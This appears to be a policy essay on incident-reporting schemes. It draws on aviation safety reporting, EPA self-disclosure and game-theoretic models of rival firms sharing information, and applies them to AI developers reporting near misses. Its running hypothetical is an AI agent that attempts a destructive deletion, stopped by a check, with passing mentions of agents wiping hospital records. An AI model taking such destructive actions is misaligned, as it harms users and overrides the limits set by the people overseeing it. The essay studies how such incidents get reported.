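The reports that airlines forward to NASA come from their Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). To start an ASAP, an airline signs a memorandum of understanding with the FAA and, usually, the union of the employees covered. In January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 such agreements covering pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). Air Facts Journal later counted over 500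 participating organisations.

An employee's report goes first to the airline's ASAP manager, who forwards it to an event review committee with members from the company, the union and the FAA. The committee decides whether to accept the report and how to correct the problem. If it accepts the report by consensus, the FAA generally takes no action against the reporter over an apparent violation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If it rejects the report, the reporter could face enforcement. Because acceptance requires consensus, the company and the union can't accept a report over the FAA member's objection.

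Unlike NASA, the committee can recommend retraining for a particular pilot or work with the airline on a checklist that crews keep getting wrong. The FAA can end an airline's ASAP if the airline doesn't complete corrective actions that every committee member accepts.

Much of the argument about discipline under ASAP concerns "sole-source" reports, which describe events that nobody would otherwise have known about. Suppose a mechanic realises on the way home that he skipped a step in a repair, and files a sole-source report. If the airline punishes him, the next mechanic in his position will keep quiet, and the airline will have gained nothing. The captain's report is not sole-source, because the controller caught her mistake. Her airline could argue that it would have found out anyway, and that a pilot shouldn't be able to escape discipline by filing quickly. Her union could answer that when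 she decides whether to file, she can't know what the airline will later claim to have learned from someone else.

### When the pilots withdrew

Disputes over discipline helped to break up several programmes. Delta's pilots ended theirs in December 2006, and by May 2009 the pilots of American Airlines, Comair and US Airways had done the same. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General attributed the withdrawals to conflicting views about how airlines had treated pilots who reported. Pilots and airlines disagreed about whether an airline could discipline someone over a reported event if it had learned of the event independently, and about what counted as discipline. The Air Line Pilots Association said that many pilots regarded any corrective action after a report as punishment, even a simulator session or an extra check of their flying. An airline may see a simulator session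 as help, but pilots have some reason to see it as punishment because they could do badly in it.

Pilots without an ASAP could still report to NASA. But the FAA's waiver restrains only the FAA, and these pilots were worried about their employers.

The number of reports the airlines lost is hard to establish because airlines keep the ASAP records themselves. When the inspector general's auditors wanted to check how often ASAP committees had accepted accidents, confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the records, and the FAA had no national figures. The withdrawals are better evidence of what pilots valued. Pilots gave up a promise of leniency from the regulator because they didn't trust the terms on which their employers would treat them.

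Delta's pilots resumed their programme in January 2009, at the FAA's urging, after about two years without one. By May, US Airways had a new agreement with its pilots and American was working on one. That month the trade association NATA warned in *Federal Report Criticizes FAA's Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) that the inspector general's findings could endanger the whole programme unless the FAA dealt with them quickly. The inspector general wanted each agreement to state clearly that the committee could recommend corrective or administrative action. That would have told pilots beforehand that a report might lead to retraining, but it would not have settled when an airline could impose discipline on its own.

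### The charge of amnesty

One objection to these programmes is that they let people escape punishment for bad behaviour by filing a report. The inspector general's review began with a complaint of this kind. In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak in an engine that two pilots were running. Within 24 hours the pilots asked to have the accident included in their airline's ASAP, and the committee accepted it.

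An FAA inspector objected that the pilots had been reckless to run the engine at high power while still at the passenger gate, and asked whether the agency should close a case involving a death with only minor administrative action. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the pilots' airline, and later gave it confidential information about the complaint. This member first saw the pilots' report at the committee's meeting, seven days after the accident, although the company and union members had received it immediately. The pilots got letters of warning for careless operation.

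ASRS would not have protected them. NASA would have forwarded the report with their names on it, and the FAA's waiver excludes accidents. The inspector general recommended a similar exclusion for ASAP, because the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents anyway. The same reasoning applies in other industries, because a regulator offers leniency to get information it would not otherwise get and has no reason to offer it for a death it already knows about.

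Deliberate misconduct is harder to exclude, because someone has to decide what was deliberate. ASAP rejects reports that involve "intentional disregard for safety", but the FAA's guidance gave two examples without defining the phrase. In one, a first officer claimed to have inspected the aircraft but hadn't checked the top of the wing for ice, which led to an emergency landing. In the other, a mechanic knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant to avoid a delay. Almost anyone would call both deliberate. Several people who answered FAA surveys between 2005 and 2007 said they had trouble interpreting the phrase, and the inspector and the committee reached opposite conclusions about the El Paso death. It is easy to agree with just culture's distinction between recklessness and honest mistakes, but harder for a committee to apply it to a colleague.

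The inspector general found that some committees treated ASAP as an amnesty and thought any corrective action inappropriate. The same problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude, also recurred from quarter to quarter with the same proposed remedies. These findings give the objection some support, but the auditors reviewed ASAP at only three airlines and could not see the underlying records, so they showed how misconduct could go unaddressed but not how often it did. They also said they did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines and penalties.

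One old estimate for ASRS comes from its managers, who had an interest in the answer. They looked at about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report. Of those, 21 concerned deliberate acts or other matters outside the waiver, and FAA staff had apparently not realised that they could still act on them. The sample doesn't contradict Bond's complaint, since 116 blocked cases is a lot compared with 324 completed ones, but it suggests that at least some offenders escaped because the FAA misunderstood its own rules.

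### Why people kept filing

The FAA had offered immunity before 1975, in a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft that ran from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew the immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the scheme, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites. The witness led a business aviation group and wanted to keep the ASRS waiver, so he had a reason to stress this example. If his account is right, a promise of immunity from the FAA was once enough to bring in reports, but a similar promise in 1975 brought in almost none. One likely reason is that pilots had seen the agency withdraw the earlier immunity.

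Pilots who reported to NASA no longer had to trust the FAA with their reports. NASA could not punish them, and once it had returned the strip, it could not identify them even if someone demanded it. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement in 1976 came from the move to NASA alone, because pilots' and controllers' organisations began recommending the system at the same time. But the number of reports kept growing after the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, so having NASA receive the reports probably mattered more than the waiver's breadth. Some waiver still seems necessary, because confidentiality can't help a pilot whose mistake a controller has already seen.

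The regulator takes part in ASAP, and reporters are still exposed to discipline by their employer, so the programme depends much more on the agreement among the three. Pilots at four airlines left when they lost trust in their agreements, despite the FAA's leniency.

Neither programme does nearly as much for companies. NASA describes the people who report to ASRS as individuals and not businesses, and the waiver protects the person who filed. ASAP limits what happens to employees. After the El Paso death, the pilots received warnings while the FAA's investigation recommended a $55,000 penalty against their airline. What ASRS mainly offers an airline is the omission of its name from the database, and this may be part of the reason that airlines are willing to forward so many reports. (They also pool safety data with one another under separate arrangements.)

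Leaving out the airline's name works well when dozens of airlines fly similar aircraft into the same airports, because the report could be about any of them. An AI scheme modelled on ASRS could protect the engineer who found the blocked deletion much as ASRS protects the captain. It would protect her employer less, because there are only a few frontier developers and a rival might recognise the product from the description of what it did.

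## Working out whether a report will be filed

The captain who reports to NASA spends a little time on a form and may get a waiver in return. An AI developer deciding whether to report its agent's blocked deletion has different things to gain and lose, but it can make the same sort of comparison. For a single reporter with no rivals to worry about, filing pays when:

protection gained + value of feedback > effort + legal exposure + embarrassment

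- Protection gained is the expected punishment that filing removes. If the regulator has a chance *p* of finding out anyway, and would then impose a penalty *F* on someone who had kept quiet, protection is worth *p* × *F*.
- The value of feedback is whatever good the reporter expects to follow from the report, such as a corrected chart, a warning to colleagues, or advice on how others solved the problem.
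- Effort is the time it takes to write the report and answer questions about it.
- Legal exposure is any punishment or claim that the report itself brings, such as a reduced fine, a lawsuit that nobody could otherwise have filed, or discipline by an employer.
- Embarrassment is the loss of standing with colleagues, managers or customers.

These are all the reporter's own estimates, so a promise of leniency that few people believe, like the FAA's in 1975, counts for little.

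### When owning up costs less than silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the classic result about the protection term. It starts from an economic model in which the authorities catch only some of the people who cause harm, and adds the option for those people to report themselves.

A violator who cares only about the penalty will report when the fixed penalty for reporting, *r*, is no greater than the average penalty for staying silent, *p* × *F*. Here *p* is the probability that the regulator finds out, and *F* is the penalty if it does. If the two amounts are equal, the regulator can make reporting cheaper by lowering *r* by a dollar.

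A discount for confessing doesn't weaken deterrence if the regulator sets *r* equal to *p* × *F*, because a person deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect the people who report, and violators face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. Someone who dislikes risk might pay somewhat more than *p* × *F* to avoid the gamble.

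Here is an example with invented numbers. A chemical plant has had an illegal leak. The penalty is $100,000, and the regulator has a one in five chance of discovering the leak, so silence costs the plant $20,000 on average. If the regulator charges $15,000 to plants that report, this plant saves $5,000 on average by reporting. If the charge is $30,000, the plant does not report.

The lower charge weakens the incentive to prevent leaks. Suppose the plant could have prevented the leak for $18,000. A plant that expected to pay $20,000 would have prevented it, but one that knew it could report the leak and pay $15,000 would save $3,000 by letting it happen. A regulator that wants both reports and prevention should charge just under $20,000. It must also keep looking for unreported leaks. If it cut inspections because many reports were arriving, *p* would fall and not reporting would become cheaper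 again.

This version of the model assumes that the plant knows about the leak. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that companies often have to audit themselves to find a violation, and may believe that an audit makes the regulator more likely to find out too, for instance through a disgruntled employee. Suppose an audit raises the chance of discovery in the example from 20% to 50%. Once the plant knows about the leak, staying silent costs it $50,000 on average, so it does better to report and pay $20,000. But a plant that never audits also expects to lose only $20,000, and it saves the cost of the audit. To make auditing worthwhile, the regulator has to charge less for a reported leak than the basic rule suggests, which weakens deterrence somewhat.

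### A near miss that nobody will discover

The same arithmetic is much less encouraging for a harmless near miss. The table uses invented numbers to compare the leak with two ways of reporting the blocked deletion. In the near-miss columns, the regulator has a 1% chance of finding out and could impose a $5,000 penalty for a minor breach of procedure.

| Invented figures | Chemical leak, $15,000 charge for reporting | Blocked deletion, long form and little response | Blocked deletion, short form and useful reply |
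|---|---|---|---|
| Protection gained | $20,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Value of feedback | $0 | $100 | $400 |
| Effort | $500 | $900 | $50 |
| Legal exposure | $15,000 | $300 | $50 |
| Embarrassment | $1,000 | $200 | $50 |
| Net gain from filing | $3,500 | −$1,250 | $300 |

Leniency would not get the report in the middle column filed, because even a complete amnesty is worth only the $50 that the developer expected to lose by staying silent. If the regulator relied on punishment alone, it would have to raise the penalty for not reporting a harmless event to more than $130,000, which would make the report effectively mandatory. The alternative is to make the report cheap to file and give the reporter something useful in return, as in the last column.

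The table also shows why low-stakes reports tend to disappear first. Suppose the company adds a legal review that costs $500 per report. It still gains $3,000 by reporting the leak, but it now loses $200 by reporting the near miss, so it stops reporting near misses. Because near misses leave little trace, the receiving body can't easily tell whether they have stopped happening or are just no longer being reported.

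A survey of hospital staff suggests that feedback and effort matter in practice as well. *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. Both groups named lack of feedback as a barrier more often than any other (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). Near misses were among the events staff were least likely to report. Almost everyone knew that their hospital had a reporting system, but only 43% of doctors knew how to get a form, compared with 88% of nurses.

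These are the reasons people gave, and they may find it easier to complain about feedback than to admit they fear blame, even in an anonymous survey. Still, a hospital that focused on promising immunity would not address the most common complaint.

### What companies disclosed to the EPA

Some of the best evidence about companies comes from the Audit Policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1995. If a company promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty. It also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeated violations, and those that did serious harm or might have put the public or the environment in imminent and substantial danger. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003, according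 to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007).

Because the policy makes *r* small, the model predicts that companies will disclose more when they think the EPA is likely to catch them. *Turning Themselves In* (Short and Toffel, 2005), an earlier working paper by the same two researchers, tested this. They assembled a dataset on the policy's use and examined possible predictors of disclosure, including enforcement, state law, community pressure and the characteristics of each organisation. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had targeted them for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

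The EPA sometimes made the threat explicit. For example, it wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to disclose violations before federal and state inspections increased. A mill that received the letter learned that *p* was about to rise and that *r* was still low.

The association with enforcement probably overstates the effect of fear. The EPA tends to target industries where it expects violations, so companies in those industries may have had more to disclose. An inspection can also alert a company to a violation it had missed.

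*Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* (2006), however, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but whose violations regulators had discovered. The comparison group may explain the result. Companies whose violations regulators discovered are likely to have had more inspections than most, so the companies that disclosed might not stand out against them even if inspections do prompt disclosure. But Toffel and Short cite a study by Stretesky and Gabriel that used the same kind of comparison group and found more disclosure in industries and regions with frequent inspections. On balance, the evidence favours a link between enforcement and disclosure, though not especially strongly.

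The violations that companies disclosed to the EPA fit less well with the claim that low-stakes reports disappear first. If that were so, the EPA should have received mostly reports of major violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the disclosed violations were relatively minor, and more often concerned missing reports than emissions. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* found the same tendency.

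The likely explanation is that a missing form and a near miss are minor in different ways. The company was legally required to file the form, the EPA can notice and penalize its absence, and admitting the lapse does the company little harm. The blocked deletion may have broken no rule, and nobody outside the company is likely to find out about it. The policy offers no leniency for the most harmful violations, and admitting to one could invite lawsuits. Toffel and Short cite Pfaff and Sanchirico's suggestion that disclosing significant violations was a "bad deal" for companies. So a company may not file a low-stakes report when the threat of enforcement is weak compared with the effort of filing, and it may not file a serious one because the legal risk is too great.

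Companies that disclose violations may also get fewer inspections, a benefit the EPA never promised. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that regulators gave an "inspection holiday" to disclosing facilities that already had clean records, but found no such benefit for facilities with poor records. Fewer inspections save staff time and make regulators less likely to discover later violations. Favoring facilities with clean records makes sense for a regulator deciding whom to trust, but it gives the companies with the most to disclose less reason to do so.

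After committing to police themselves, the clean-record facilities also had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Toffel and Short concluded in their 2011 version of the study that the lighter enforcement was warranted. It is hard to rule out that companies disclosed because they were already improving, but even then disclosure would be a useful signal to the regulator.

*Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that companies disclosed more often where state law gave them immunity from penalties. It found no evidence that "audit privilege", which keeps a company's internal audit documents out of legal proceedings, made any difference. Companies may care more about avoiding penalties than about protecting documents, but audit privilege could have had an effect that the study didn't detect.

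### The engineer and her employer

When the engineer finds the blocked deletion in the logs, she and her employer weigh different benefits and risks of reporting it. She might value advice on how to stop it happening again, but she risks annoying her manager or losing her job. The company has to consider lawsuits, worried customers and, if it has competitors, lost business. Reporting could easily be worthwhile for her but not for the company.

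Sometimes the company wants to report an incident and the employee does not. Suppose an employee at the chemical plant caused the leak by skipping a maintenance check. The company might be willing to report the leak to reduce its penalty, while the employee would rather nobody investigated it. He may fear dismissal whatever the regulator promises the company, much as the pilots who left their airlines' programmes feared discipline.

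Leniency schemes are mostly designed for companies. Angelucci and Han, in a study of corporate crime, note that these schemes often shield the employees involved as well, which removes some of the conflict between company and employee. Schemes for employees who report are rare, and they don't set out consistently how the company itself will be punished. A company therefore can't be sure how much leniency it will get if an employee reports first. This gives it a reason to report before the employee does, but also to discourage employees from reporting at all.

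Whistleblower protection is meant to stop the second response. It generally makes it illegal for an employer to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for making a report the law covers. This reduces the engineer's risk in filing but doesn't remove it. She may have to prove that her dismissal was retaliation, which can take years, and the law can't stop her colleagues from turning cold or guarantee that another company will hire her. It also doesn't shorten the form or oblige anyone to reply. Many such laws cover reports of suspected lawbreaking or serious danger, so a near miss that broke no rule may fall outside them. And protection against retaliation doesn't necessarily excuse the reporter's own mistakes, so just culture and safe harbours are still needed.

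Whistleblower protection can also affect whether an employer files a report, even though it doesn't protect the employer. If employees feel safe reporting, the regulator is more likely to find out about a violation that the company conceals. In the leak example, doubling the chance of discovery from 20% to 40% would raise the average cost of silence from $20,000 to $40,000. For the blocked deletion, even a tenfold increase, from 1% to 10%, would raise it only from $50 to $500, and filing the long-form report would still leave the company $800 worse off. Protecting whistleblowers therefore does much more to get serious violations reported than harmless near misses.

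Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that employees respond to signs that a report will matter. They studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, about facilities that had broken safety rules. Because OSHA used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, the researchers could compare otherwise similar cases. After a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry.

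The increase was larger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or featured misconduct that a whistleblower had reported, and in counties with stronger employee protections and less OSHA monitoring. The additional tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. This is good evidence that protection and visible results reinforce each other, and that tips can partly make up for a shortage of inspectors. But the evidence concerns complaints about unsafe workplaces, so it doesn't show whether the same measures would bring in reports of close calls.

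There is a possible cost too, because a company that fears its employees will report whatever an internal audit finds may do fewer audits.

### Duty and habit

One objection is that few people make this calculation. A nurse who finds a patient on the floor fills in a form because that is what nurses do after a fall. On this view, professional duty and habit explain reporting better than penalties and rewards do.

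The Australian survey gives the objection some support. Staff were most likely to report events that people often see and habitually report, such as falls. In the same hospitals, with the same reporting systems, 89% of nurses had filed a report at some point, compared with 64% of doctors. Differences in professional custom are a natural explanation. Aviation offers similar evidence, since many people report to NASA even when they have no infraction to excuse.

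But the effort of filing a report may also explain part of the gap between nurses and doctors, since nurses were twice as likely to know how to get a form. People who habitually report can stop when the consequences of reporting change. Delta's pilots withdrew from their reporting programme in 2006, although their duty to their passengers had not changed.

The decision rule could account for reports filed out of duty by counting a sense of duty as one more benefit of filing. That is reasonable up to a point, because people do feel better for having warned others. But if that benefit can be as large as necessary to explain any report, the rule no longer predicts anything. The rule is more useful as a guide to how reporting changes when conditions change. Duty and habit may keep people filing when the gains are small, and even when filing is a mild nuisance, but probably not for long when filing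 puts their jobs at real risk.

They probably influence a company's decision less than an individual's. The engineer can file out of conscience in ten minutes, but a report from her employer may have to pass a manager, a lawyer and perhaps an executive, any of whom can ask whether it is worth sending. A company can still make reporting routine, and the EPA tried to encourage this by requiring companies that used the Audit Policy to have systematic internal audits. Large companies use the policy more, perhaps because of such routines as well as fear of inspection, since they are more likely to employ people whose job is to find and disclose violations.

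## What changes when the reporters are rivals

The decision rule for a single reporter leaves out what other companies do with the report. A developer that warns its rivals about a near miss helps them compete, and gets nothing back unless they share their own near misses. A small model shows when rivals would keep sharing.

### A sharing game

Suppose each of *n* firms has one near miss per period and decides whether to share it with the others. Sharing costs the firm *c*, which covers staff time, legal risk and any lost business. Each other firm gains *b* from the report. The firm that shares gains nothing from its own report, because it already knows what happened.

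In an example with five firms, where *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, a firm that files a report loses 3 and the other four gain a total of 4. The table shows one firm's payoff.

| | The other four share | The other four stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shares | 1 | −3 |
| The firm stays silent | 4 | 0 |

The firm is better off by 3 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. Every firm is in the same position, so in a single round nobody shares and everyone gets 0, although each would have got 1 if all had shared. The same problem arises whenever *c* is above zero but below (*n* − 1)*b*.

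Companies deal with one another more than once, though. Suppose each firm shares for as long as everyone else does, and stops for good once anyone stays silent. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next period compared with this one. A firm that keeps sharing gets (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* every period, which adds up to that amount divided by 1 − *w*. A firm that stays silent gets (*n* − 1)*b* once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when

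((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) ≥ (*n* − 1)*b*

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ *c* / ((*n* − 1)*b*)

For the five firms, the threshold weight is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75. At a weight of 0.9, continued sharing is worth 10 to each firm, more than the 4 it could get from one round of silence. At 0.6, sharing is worth 2.5, so a firm would take the 4 and let the arrangement end.

Even a patient firm gives less weight to future benefits if it doubts that it will still be in business, or believes that whoever builds the next model first will win the market. A developer that expects the race to be over in a year has little reason to protect a reporting arrangement whose benefits are spread over five years.

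### Silence that nobody can punish

This condition is optimistic because it assumes everyone can see who shared. But near misses happen irregularly, so when a firm files no reports, others can't tell whether it had none to file or withheld them.

Suppose the other firms discover only a fraction *d* of the near misses that a firm conceals, perhaps because an employee changes jobs and talks. The condition then becomes

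*w* ≥ *c* / (*c* + *d*((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*))

If the others discover every concealed near miss, the required weight on the future is 0.75, as before. It rises to about 0.94 if they discover one in five and about 0.98 if they discover one in twenty, and few companies give the future that much weight.

The firms could instead punish any member that files no reports, but this would punish honest members too. Suppose an honest firm has a near miss in half of all quarters, and the five firms agree to stop sharing if any member files nothing for a year. An honest firm has a one in sixteen chance of having nothing to report in a given year. If all five are honest, the chance that at least one has such a year is about 28%, so the arrangement would more likely than not collapse within three years. A dishonest firm could satisfy the rule by filing one trivial report a year and withholding the near misses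 that would be useful to its rivals.

### When a rival has the accident

Accidents can make sharing either more or less attractive. If one developer's agent wipes a hospital's records, customers may lose trust in every company's agents, and legislators may restrict them all. A developer that warns its rivals therefore also protects itself. Suppose each rival's lower accident risk is worth 0.5 to the firm that sent the warning. With four rivals, the net cost of sharing falls from 3 to 1, and the required weight falls to 0.25 or less.

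If customers instead leave the unlucky developer for its competitors, a firm that sends a warning loses business it would have won. At 0.5 per rival, the net loss from sharing rises to 5. That is more than the 4 that the other firms' reports are worth, so the firm would not share even if it were certain that everyone else would.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the event. Customers who hear that one company's agent deleted a database can switch to another supplier, but an accident that frightened people about AI in general would leave them no safer supplier to choose. Developers may therefore have more reason to share near misses that point towards a catastrophe than ones that reveal an ordinary product fault.

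### Why customers don't force disclosure

Economists have a well-known argument that companies can be expected to disclose bad news even without agreeing among themselves to do so. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that the missing facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently in 1981, according to lecture notes from Duke University (2025).

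This is known as unravelling, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 disclose theirs. An employer would guess that a student who doesn't disclose has a 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the guess for the remaining students drops to 2.45, which leads more of them to disclose, and this continues until everyone has. By the same logic, the developer with the fewest near misses would publish its record, the next safest would follow, and customers would assume the worst of any developer that published nothing.

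The argument fails if customers can't tell whether a developer has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

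Here is an AI version with invented numbers. Customers would pay $120 a month for an agent they knew to be unusually safe, $100 for an average one, and $80 for one they knew to attempt destructive commands. A quarter of agents are unusually safe, half are average, and a quarter attempt destructive commands. Half of developers have tested their agents well enough to know which kind they have, and the rest can't prove that they don't know.

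Developers with good or average results publish them. Most of those that stay silent never ran the tests, and the rest got bad results. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average value across both, which is $96. A developer that knows its agent is dangerous therefore earns $16 more by saying nothing than by admitting it. If nine in ten developers had run the tests, customers would be more suspicious of silence and the price would drop to about $86, but a developer with bad results would still earn about $6 more by staying silent.

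Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, calls this the "benefit of doubt" and shows that companies disclose more as outsiders become more certain that they have information. A rule that made every developer log and test its agents would therefore make silence less attractive, even if it didn't require any reports. Jiang also covers a simpler reason for silence, which is that disclosure can give competitors useful information. The more this would hurt a company, the better its news must be before it will disclose. This is the usual reason to expect competition to reduce disclosure.

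Evidence from other markets suggests that customers would be wrong to assume the worst of companies that don't disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them. Middling schools and restaurants had more reason to distinguish themselves from worse ones. However, Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they wait. So the models probably exaggerate how much companies hide.

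A confidential channel further weakens market pressure to report. If the body receiving reports keeps developers' names secret, customers can't reward developers that report or penalize rivals that don't.

### Two models of sharing with competitors

In the early 2000s the US government encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks through centres set up for each sector, and economists asked whether competitors would do it. Two of their models produced partly opposite results.

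Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, considered two firms that each spend money to prevent break-ins and can share some of what they learn. If an outside body enforces sharing at no cost, both firms are better off because each gets some protection from the other's spending, but security doesn't necessarily improve. In one of their examples, a firm that would lose 100 in a break-in cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares. Its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, but its spending and expected losses together fall by about 7%.

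In Gordon and colleagues' model, firms that choose for themselves how much security information to share end up sharing none. When a firm shares, its partner becomes safer, spends less on security, and then has less to offer in return. The model leaves out embarrassment and lost customers, so the result doesn't depend on either. It also leaves out the more obvious problem, that a firm which profits from a break-in at a rival has a reason not to help prevent it.

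Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that firms may share more security information when competition is stronger. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. The firms share more when customers can more easily substitute one product for the other.

The explanation is that sharing gives a rival less reason to cut its prices. When a firm shares, its rival's product becomes more attractive, so the rival can charge more. The firm can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. Firms that sell near-identical products would lose the most in a price war, so they gain the most from sharing.

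Sharing between rival firms depends on customers being reassured when they learn that the firms are cooperating on security. If cooperation makes customers more wary instead, the model's only equilibrium is for neither firm to share anything. Even when customers are reassured, the firms never share everything, because a leak would drive some customers away. Some would switch to the rival, while loyal customers would stop buying from either firm.

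The result is a good reason to doubt that stronger competition always means less sharing, but it is weaker support for optimism about AI, because the firms in the model compete on price, whereas frontier developers also compete to release more capable models first. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing becomes less attractive when it lowers a rival's cost per unit, because the rival can use the savings to undercut the firm that shared. A near-miss report that lets a rival release its agent sooner would probably have a similar effect.

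Joining a sharing scheme may also reassure customers about a developer, even though they can't see how much it files. A developer could therefore join for the publicity and then withhold reports. Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledge that members might break their promise to share after joining.

Both models imply that companies left to themselves will share less than would be best for society. The limited evidence on AI developers is consistent with this. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. But private exchanges might leave no public evidence.

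### Hiding one report among five firms

Anonymity could remove much of the disadvantage of sharing incident reports, but it protects frontier developers less than pilots because there are far fewer of them. Suppose NASA publishes a report that could have come from any of 5,000 pilots. If a reader notices a detail that is ten times as likely to have come from one particular pilot as from any other, the chance that this pilot wrote the report is still only 10 in 5,009, or about 0.2%.

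Now suppose the report came from one of five AI developers, and a technical detail in it is ten times as likely to have come from one of them as from any other. The chance that this developer filed the report is 10 in 14, or 71%. A reader who works for one of the other four can rule out their own company, which raises the chance to 77%. A second, unrelated detail that points just as strongly to the same developer would raise it to 97%.

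The receiving body can remove such details, but the report's usefulness often depends on them. An engineer at another company would want to know which command the agent issued, what it was trying to achieve and which check stopped it. Without those details, the engineer would learn only that an AI agent somewhere tried to delete something and failed.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, describes the same trade-off for databases. Categories that are too broad hide important differences between incidents, but if they are too fine, a rare combination can identify the source. The paper suggests different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing the incident and for court cases.

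*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a larger role for insurers in AI safety, is more optimistic and calls anonymising and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". This is plausible for businesses that use AI agents, since thousands of them could have similar problems. It is much less plausible for a detailed account of one near miss at one of five frontier developers, because engineering can't increase the number of developers the report could have come from.

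### Changing the payoffs

Because anonymity can't remove the disadvantages of sharing, a reporting scheme for developers has to change what they gain by sharing or lose by staying silent.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers who contribute safety information should receive any from the others. In the five-firm game, a silent firm would then get 0 instead of 4, while a firm that shared would get 1, so sharing would be the better choice even in a single round. Firms would also give away less to rivals by sharing, because developers would exchange information about risks, harms and safeguards, while commercially sensitive details of how they build and deploy their models would go only to governments.

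Deciding what counts as a contribution is difficult. A developer that had no near misses this quarter has nothing to contribute, and excluding it would be unfair and dangerous. The scheme could accept a signed statement that there was nothing to report, but a dishonest developer could sign a false one. Exclusion also harms the public, because the excluded developer's customers remain exposed to faults that its competitors already know how to fix.

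Another option is an intermediary that collects full reports and releases only combined results. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated sharing organisation for AI that would use anonymisation, aggregation and controls on who can see what. With only five members, even totals can reveal a lot. If the intermediary announces three attempted deletions in a quarter, a developer that filed two of them knows its rivals reported one. The intermediary could wait until three developers had reported the same problem, but it would be holding back the warning after the first near miss, when it would be most useful.

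Members also have to trust the intermediary. Gal-Or and Ghose report that in 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. The company claimed that CERT had passed its reports to third parties, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list. An intermediary that held every frontier developer's near-miss reports would be a more tempting target than any single developer.

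Insurers could act as intermediaries, since they need incident data to set premiums. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that insurers have historically withheld data that might help them price new products better than their competitors. A developer might also hesitate to tell its insurer about a close call if it expected the report to raise its premium.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest refundable deposits, which each developer would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as it participated in good faith. A deposit is useful because a developer can't escape the penalty by leaving the scheme. In the example, a deposit of 3 would offset the cost of sharing if other members could detect every concealed near miss. If they could detect only one in five, the deposit at risk would have to be 15. Someone would also have to judge good faith, which is easy when a developer refuses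 to take part at all but hard when it files ten unimportant reports and withholds an important one.

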